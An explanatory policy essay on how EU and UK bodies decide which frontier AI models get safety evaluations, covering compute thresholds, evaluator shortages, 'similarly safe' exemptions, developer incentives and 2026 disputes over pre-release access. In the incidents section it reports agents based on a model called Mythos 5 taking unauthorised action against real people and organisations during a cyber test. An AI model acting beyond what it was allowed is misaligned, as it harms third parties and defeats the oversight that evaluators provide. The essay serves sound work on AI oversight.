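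The Commission did designate ChatGPT in August 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that the Commission had classed the chatbot as a very large online search engine after it passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. The decision depended on the number of users, not training compute.

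### When the threshold catches too many models

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the threshold might soon cover too many models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said it had applied to only a handful of models when the Act passed, and cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to between five and 15 companies.

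There are too few outside evaluators to assess hundreds of models. Suppose 200 models qualify, and developers have to commission a separate external evaluation of each model for each of the four risks on the Code's compulsory list, or 800 evaluations in total. If each evaluation takes one team 20 working days, a team can do about 11 a year, so the work would take 73 teams a year. Even if three-quarters of the evaluations were unnecessary, the rest would need 18 teams working full time for a year, and the field has only a handful of small groups.

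The chairs suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, add measures based on capability, set up a fast way for developers to contest the presumption, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models. Handling exceptions one by one would be the worst choice if most models above the threshold no longer belong there, because the Commission would keep correcting the same fault in the rule.

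Raising the compute threshold would be the quickest fix, but it wouldn't help with models that get more of their ability from long computation when they are used than from training. Capability tests would catch those models, but nobody can run the tests until a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute in advance. The Commission could reasonably keep a compute threshold as an early warning and use capability tests to decide which models must meet the full duties.

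The Commission may already be narrowing its attention. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. That number is within the range the chairs had in mind, and choosing the companies required someone to decide which models count as most advanced.

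### How developers screen their own models

Developers make most of the early choices about their models because they have them first. Companies that sign the Code agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. The company chooses these points and must describe and justify them in its safety framework. If the results are worrying, it broadens or deepens its assessment. It must do a full assessment before putting a new model on the market, regardless of the lighter-touch results.

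Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft uses quick benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, to decide which models to evaluate in depth. It treats high scores as leading indicators of danger. If a model shows frontier-level ability, Microsoft then assesses whether it could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or act with advanced autonomy. This reduces the number of models to evaluate in depth, unlike NVIDIA's highest-score rule, which puts every frontier model in the same category. However, the benchmarks could miss a model that is mediocre at general reasoning but knows a great deal about viruses.

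The Code deals with that problem better in its own exemption, which excuses a "similarly safe or safer" model from external evaluation. The developer compares the new model with a reference model that it has good reason to consider safe. The new model qualifies, for a particular risk, if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen
- the model scores no higher, apart from negligible or harmless differences, on quick tests of both general abilities and abilities specific to that risk
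- the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Considering the value of information is useful here, because outside experts would probably learn little from a minor update to a model they had already examined. That was the reason for dropping B in the earlier example.

The exemption has a gap because outside experts may never have examined the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter can serve as the reference without going through the Code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A model that was itself exempt from external evaluation can also become the reference for the next model, once the developer has finished the rest of the assessment.

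Small increases could therefore add up. Suppose a developer treats a two-point rise on a 100-point biology test as harmless and releases five updates, each scoring two points higher than the last. Each update counts as similarly safe, yet the fifth scores ten points above the original. If the developer had to compare every update with the last version that outsiders tested, here the original, the second update would already be four points higher and would no longer qualify. The chapter requires good grounds for ignoring each increase, and an honest developer would notice the trend, but a fixed reference would protect better.

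A developer can also go without external evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If hundreds of models needed outside evaluators, this exception could become routine.

### Who gains when a screen finds nothing

A negative result at any of these steps saves somebody work, but it benefits some parties much more than others.

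| Decision | Who makes it | What that party gains from a negative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether light tests justify expert work (UK) | The institute's staff | Time for other models |
| Whether training passed 10²⁵ operations | The developer, which reports its own figure | Fewer legal duties |
| Whether a model above the threshold is an exception | The Commission, using the developer's arguments | Less to supervise |
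| Whether to designate a model below it | The Commission, sometimes after a panel alert | Less to supervise, and no dispute with the developer |
| Whether a model is similarly safe | The developer | No outside evaluators |
| Whether leading indicators justify a deeper assessment | Microsoft | A cheaper and faster release |

Although a developer gains nothing by missing a danger that later causes a disaster, it pays for a delay immediately, while the disaster may never happen or may hurt other people more than the company. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If there is a 10% chance that the Commission discovers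 a careless screen and imposes the full amount, the expected fine is €60 million. A delay that costs €100 million would still be more expensive, although in serious cases the Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model, which could cost far more.

Several measures that take little effort would make these screens more trustworthy. A developer could choose its quick tests and decide how large an increase counts as "negligible" before it sees any scores, and report those choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An outside evaluator could pick one in every ten cleared models for a closer look, so that the developer couldn't predict which negative results the evaluator would check.

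The developer should also keep the person who wants to release a model out of the decision to clear it. The Code already requires companies to divide responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Someone in the assurance role could review the risk owners' negative screens, though this reviewer would still be less independent than an outsider because they work for the same company as the risk owners.

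OpenAI has gone some way towards outside checks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements it announced in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps and possible improvements, which is the most relevant task here because it could expose a screen that misses problems. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and Apollo will have access to selected models, including some that OpenAI hasn't released. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed what each would work on, so the arrangement would be stronger if they could also pick a model that OpenAI hadn't offered.

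### Incidents and access in 2026

Some of the closest examinations in 2026 began with an incident rather than a ranking. OpenAI's agreements followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the political pressure after it. The AI Security Institute investigated why agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own cyber tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the first test of the Commission's new powers to incidents at laboratories.

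An incident is a strong reason to examine a model because it provides evidence about a danger that evaluators could previously only guess at. The Code requires signatories to take serious incidents into account when they decide how deeply to assess a model. But incidents happen without warning, and investigating them requires the same specialists as planned work. If an institute has to abandon one in three planned evaluations to investigate incidents, it should leave a third of its capacity free rather than promise evaluations it will have to cancel.

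Evaluators also need to be given the model. UK AISI has no legal power to demand access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on developers' goodwill. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

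Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. If the report is right, the US government was deciding which models British evaluators could examine, and no scored ranking or expert panel in London could have changed that.

The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that the announcement didn't name every model. Narayan was confident about access but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December the institute had tested GPT-6.2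 Astra and planned to run the same cyber test on other companies' models.

Testing a model after release is only a partial substitute. Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners, so evaluators couldn't buy access as customers. When a model is on general sale, the public version has safeguards switched on, so if it refuses to help with an attack, evaluators can't tell whether it is capable of helping. UK AISI says that good evaluation requires a version without such refusals, the ability to turn safeguards off, and the means to train the model further.

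The Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it request access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses. These powers probably wouldn't apply to a model that its developer keeps off the EU market.

An institute that cannot require developers to provide access has to consider its chance of getting each model when planning its work. Suppose testing one model is worth 10 units but the institute has only a 30% chance of getting it in time, while testing another is worth 6 units and has a 90% chance. The expected values are 3 and 5.4, so if staff can prepare for only one, they should prepare for the second. They could keep a third, open-weight model in reserve, since they can download it without anyone's permission.

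If that rule let a low chance of access push a model down the published ranking, a developer could make its model look unimportant by refusing to share it. The institute should therefore keep the ranking separate from the work plan. The ranking would show how much each test is worth, regardless of who controls the model, and the plan would show what staff can do. If the top-ranked model is missing from the plan, the institute should publish the date it asked for access and the answer it received.
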